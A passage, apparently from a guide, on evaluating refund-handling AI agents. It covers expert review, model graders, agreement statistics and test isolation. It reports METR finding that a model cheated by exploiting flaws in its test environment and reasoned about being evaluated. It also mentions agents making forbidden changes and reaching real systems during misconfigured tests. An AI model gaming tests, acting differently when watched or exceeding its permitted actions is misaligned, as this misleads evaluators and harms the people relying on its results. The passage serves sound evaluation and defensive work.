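| Later outcomes, such as appeals | Weeks of delay | Many appeals succeed |
| Model graders | A few cents per run, plus checks of the grader | Depends on the grader |

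Expert review is the most direct method. If experts examine 200 randomly chosen runs in a month, the shop pays €1,200. If they find 20 unacceptable decisions, the estimated rate is 10%, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 15%. The experts should see the claim and decide what they would accept before seeing the agent's decision, so that it doesn't influence them.

Experts also disagree with each other. Im and a colleague independently judged 120 of the runs. They agreed in 84% of cases on whether the agent had handled the request correctly, but in only 65% on whether it had complied with the airline's or shop's policy. After they clarified the criterion and judged compliance again, agreement rose to 74%. They still had to discuss 62 of the 120 runs to settle at least one disagreement. A second reviewer doubles the shop's review cost but also shows where its policy is unclear.

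In paired cases, the tester changes a detail that should affect the decision, whereas the rewordings in a metamorphic relation should leave it unchanged. One claim might show a faint mark under the lamp's base and the other a deep scratch across the front. Experts who disagree about the amounts may still agree that the second customer deserves more. An agent that refuses both claims fails the pair, but one that pays €5 and €10 passes, so the test can show that the agent distinguishes between the claims but not that it pays enough.

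Comparing decision rates can reveal unequal treatment. Suppose the agent approves 70% of 500 claims written in German and 62% of 500 written in Polish. The gap is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, Polish-speaking customers may have reported more scratches, so the shop should compare similar claims and have experts review a sample from both groups. To compare customers by age or ethnicity, the shop would also need personal data that it may not have.

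Appeals come from customers with a reason to object. Suppose the agent refuses 1,000 claims, 100 customers appeal, and staff overturn 60 of the refusals. If staff are right, at least 6% of the refusals were wrong, and as many as 96% could have been, because nobody has reviewed the 900 refusals without an appeal. Customers also don't appeal against refunds that are too generous. The shop can estimate how often both kinds of error go unnoticed by having experts review a random sample of unchallenged decisions.

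### Correcting agreement for chance

A model grader is a language model that reads a run and scores it. GPT-5.6 Sol cost Im $6.96 for 240 verdicts, or about 3 cents each. At that price, grading 10,000 claims would cost the shop about $290, compared with €60,000 for human reviewers. Before relying on the grader, the shop needs to know how closely its verdicts match those of experts.

Raw agreement, the share of runs on which both give the same verdict, can be misleading. If experts accept 180 of 200 decisions, a grader that passes everything agrees with them 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

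κ = (pₐ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₐ is the raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the two gave their verdicts independently at their usual rates. Gwet's AC1 has the same form but replaces pₑ with 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of their two pass rates.

Suppose that a second grader also passes 180 runs, but wrongly passes 10 bad decisions and wrongly fails 10 good ones:

| | Passes everything | Makes 20 mistakes |
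|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.44 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Bad decisions caught | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

For the second grader, pₑ is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.08/0.18 = 0.44. Researchers use AC1 because kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when nearly all verdicts are the same. In Im's second round on policy compliance, for example, kappa was 0.31 and AC1 was 0.60. But a grader that catches nothing gets a high AC1, so the shop should also report the share of bad decisions caught.

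Researchers often measure agreement between scores on a scale with a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more than small ones. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), a model grader gave the same score as most of the human annotators on 92.3% of 300 runs, and the weighted kappa was 0.817.

Once the shop knows a grader's error rates, it can correct the grader's results. If the grader fails a share g of all runs, catches a share c of bad decisions and wrongly fails a share f of good ones, the estimated share of bad decisions is

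(g − f) / (c − f).

The second grader has c = 10/20 and f = 10/180. If it fails 14% of next month's runs, the estimate is 19%, assuming the grader hasn't changed. With only 20 bad decisions in the comparison, c could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%, and that uncertainty alone means the estimate could be between about 13% and 35%.

### The case for model graders

In several studies, model graders that apply detailed written criteria agree closely with people. In *SecRespond* (2026), which tests how agents respond after a cyberattack, a security expert graded runs at 60 checkpoints without seeing the graders' scores. The weighted kappa was 0.94, and the graders were slightly stricter than the expert. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92 for a grader that checked one written subgoal at a time, although the researchers counted ambiguous cases as agreement, which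 raises the figures. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), the grader gave exactly the same score as people on 91.8% of 1,080 items. Its most common error was giving full credit for a partly met criterion.

Model graders also shouldn't be expected to agree with experts more than experts agree with each other. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found correlations of 0.590 and 0.723 between expert and model scores for single runs, compared with 0.651 between experts. A shop can have a model grade every claim, whereas experts can review only a sample.

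### The case against

Im tested model graders that had no detailed list of criteria. A grader based on GPT-4.1-mini read each run and judged whether the run had succeeded. When it graded the same run twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2% of runs. It passed 92.3% of the runs that the benchmark failed.

The 120 runs with human labels included 11 in which the agent made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a flight that the policy didn't allow it to cancel. They also included 55 that the annotators considered correct in every respect. Im gave three models the full text of these runs, with and without the policy document:

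| Grader | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule in code | 0 | 2 |

The policy had little effect on the weaker models, but it made GPT-5.6 Sol reject most of the correct runs. This may be because the grader counted mistakes that the agent corrected before the end of the conversation, which the annotators had agreed to ignore.

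The simple rule checks whether the agent changed the database if, and only if, the task called for a change. Its perfect result on the 11 forbidden changes was guaranteed, because Im identified them partly by the same check. The rule missed 25 runs in which the agent was right to make a change but got the content or timing wrong. The shop couldn't apply the rule to the scratched lamp, because the agent's task includes judging whether to pay anything.

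The two annotators were Im and a coworker, and all the graders came from OpenAI. But other work points to similar weaknesses. Im cites a study by Mohammadi in which graders found only 45% of the defects within a run when its final answer was correct. *BabelJudge* (2026) describes three biases in graders that compare runs: they may prefer the longer one, overlook a call to a tool that doesn't exist, or miss a wrong value in a tool call. In *CONSCIENTIA* (2026), three model graders agreed fairly well on how directly agents pursued a goal but much less on how easily others manipulated them, a more ambiguous quality.

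Written criteria probably explain much of the difference between the favourable and unfavourable results, although the models and tasks also differed. For a fixed set of test claims, the shop's experts can write such criteria in advance. For one lamp, they might note that the photograph shows a deep scratch, that a refund of €40 to €70 or an offer to take the lamp back is acceptable, and that a refusal is not. Live claims have no such notes, so a grader is more useful there for choosing which runs the experts review than for deciding which runs are good. The experts should also review some runs that the grader passed, because most of Im's graders were too lenient.

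### When a pass is not evidence of ability

METR, a nonprofit research group, evaluates AI models partly by their time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, is the estimated time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

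| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Counting the attempts as failures, METR's usual method, underestimates the model if it could have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with an ability it didn't demonstrate. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, and relied instead on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

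METR also notes that the wording of a task and the harness's prompts can affect how often a model cheats. A developer can therefore change a score by rewording the instructions, even if the model's ability stays the same.

The shop should read a sample of the runs that pass, not only those that fail. Suppose 80 of 100 runs pass legitimately, 12 fail and 8 pass in a doubtful way. The success rate is 80% if the tester counts the doubtful runs as failures, 87% if the tester discards them and 88% if the tester counts them as successes. Reporting all three figures shows readers how much that choice affects the result.

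An agent may also behave differently if it recognises a test. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was considerably aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, though it doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour because of the test. METR was somewhat reassured that the model's misbehaviour was open enough for OpenAI to detect and report. METR says it could become more concerned if future models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection.

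The shop can look for such a difference by replaying recent claims in the test environment and comparing the agent's decisions with its original ones. Suppose it refused 25% of the claims when they were live but only 10% in the test. The agent may have recognised the test, or the copies may have left out something important, such as a customer's earlier messages. Matching rates would be reassuring, but they are weak evidence about rare situations that the sample didn't include.

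### Checking that the test environment is isolated

Testers also need to know that a test can't affect anything outside it. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that agents had reached the systems of real organisations during misconfigured tests that year. When a prompt wrongly describes the environment as simulated, an agent that relies on that description may take actions it would otherwise avoid.

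The shop can check the isolation with ordinary code before any agent starts:

```python
def test_environment_is_isolated():
    assert can_connect(FAKE_PAYMENT_SERVICE)
    assert not can_connect(LIVE_PAYMENT_SERVICE)
    assert not can_connect(OUTSIDE_WEBSITE)
```

The first assertion confirms that the connection check works, since a broken check would also fail to reach the live service. The code must run in the same environment as the agent's tools, and again after every configuration change. Because the code tries only two forbidden addresses, the network should also block every destination that the shop hasn't explicitly allowed. The test environment needs its own passwords, which the live services reject. After the run, the tester should confirm that the live ledger contains no entries from test accounts.

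Realistic test data makes isolation more important. Copies of real claims make a test harder to recognise, but they may contain customers' email addresses. The shop should replace these with addresses it controls, so that any message that escapes the test environment reaches its own staff instead of a customer.
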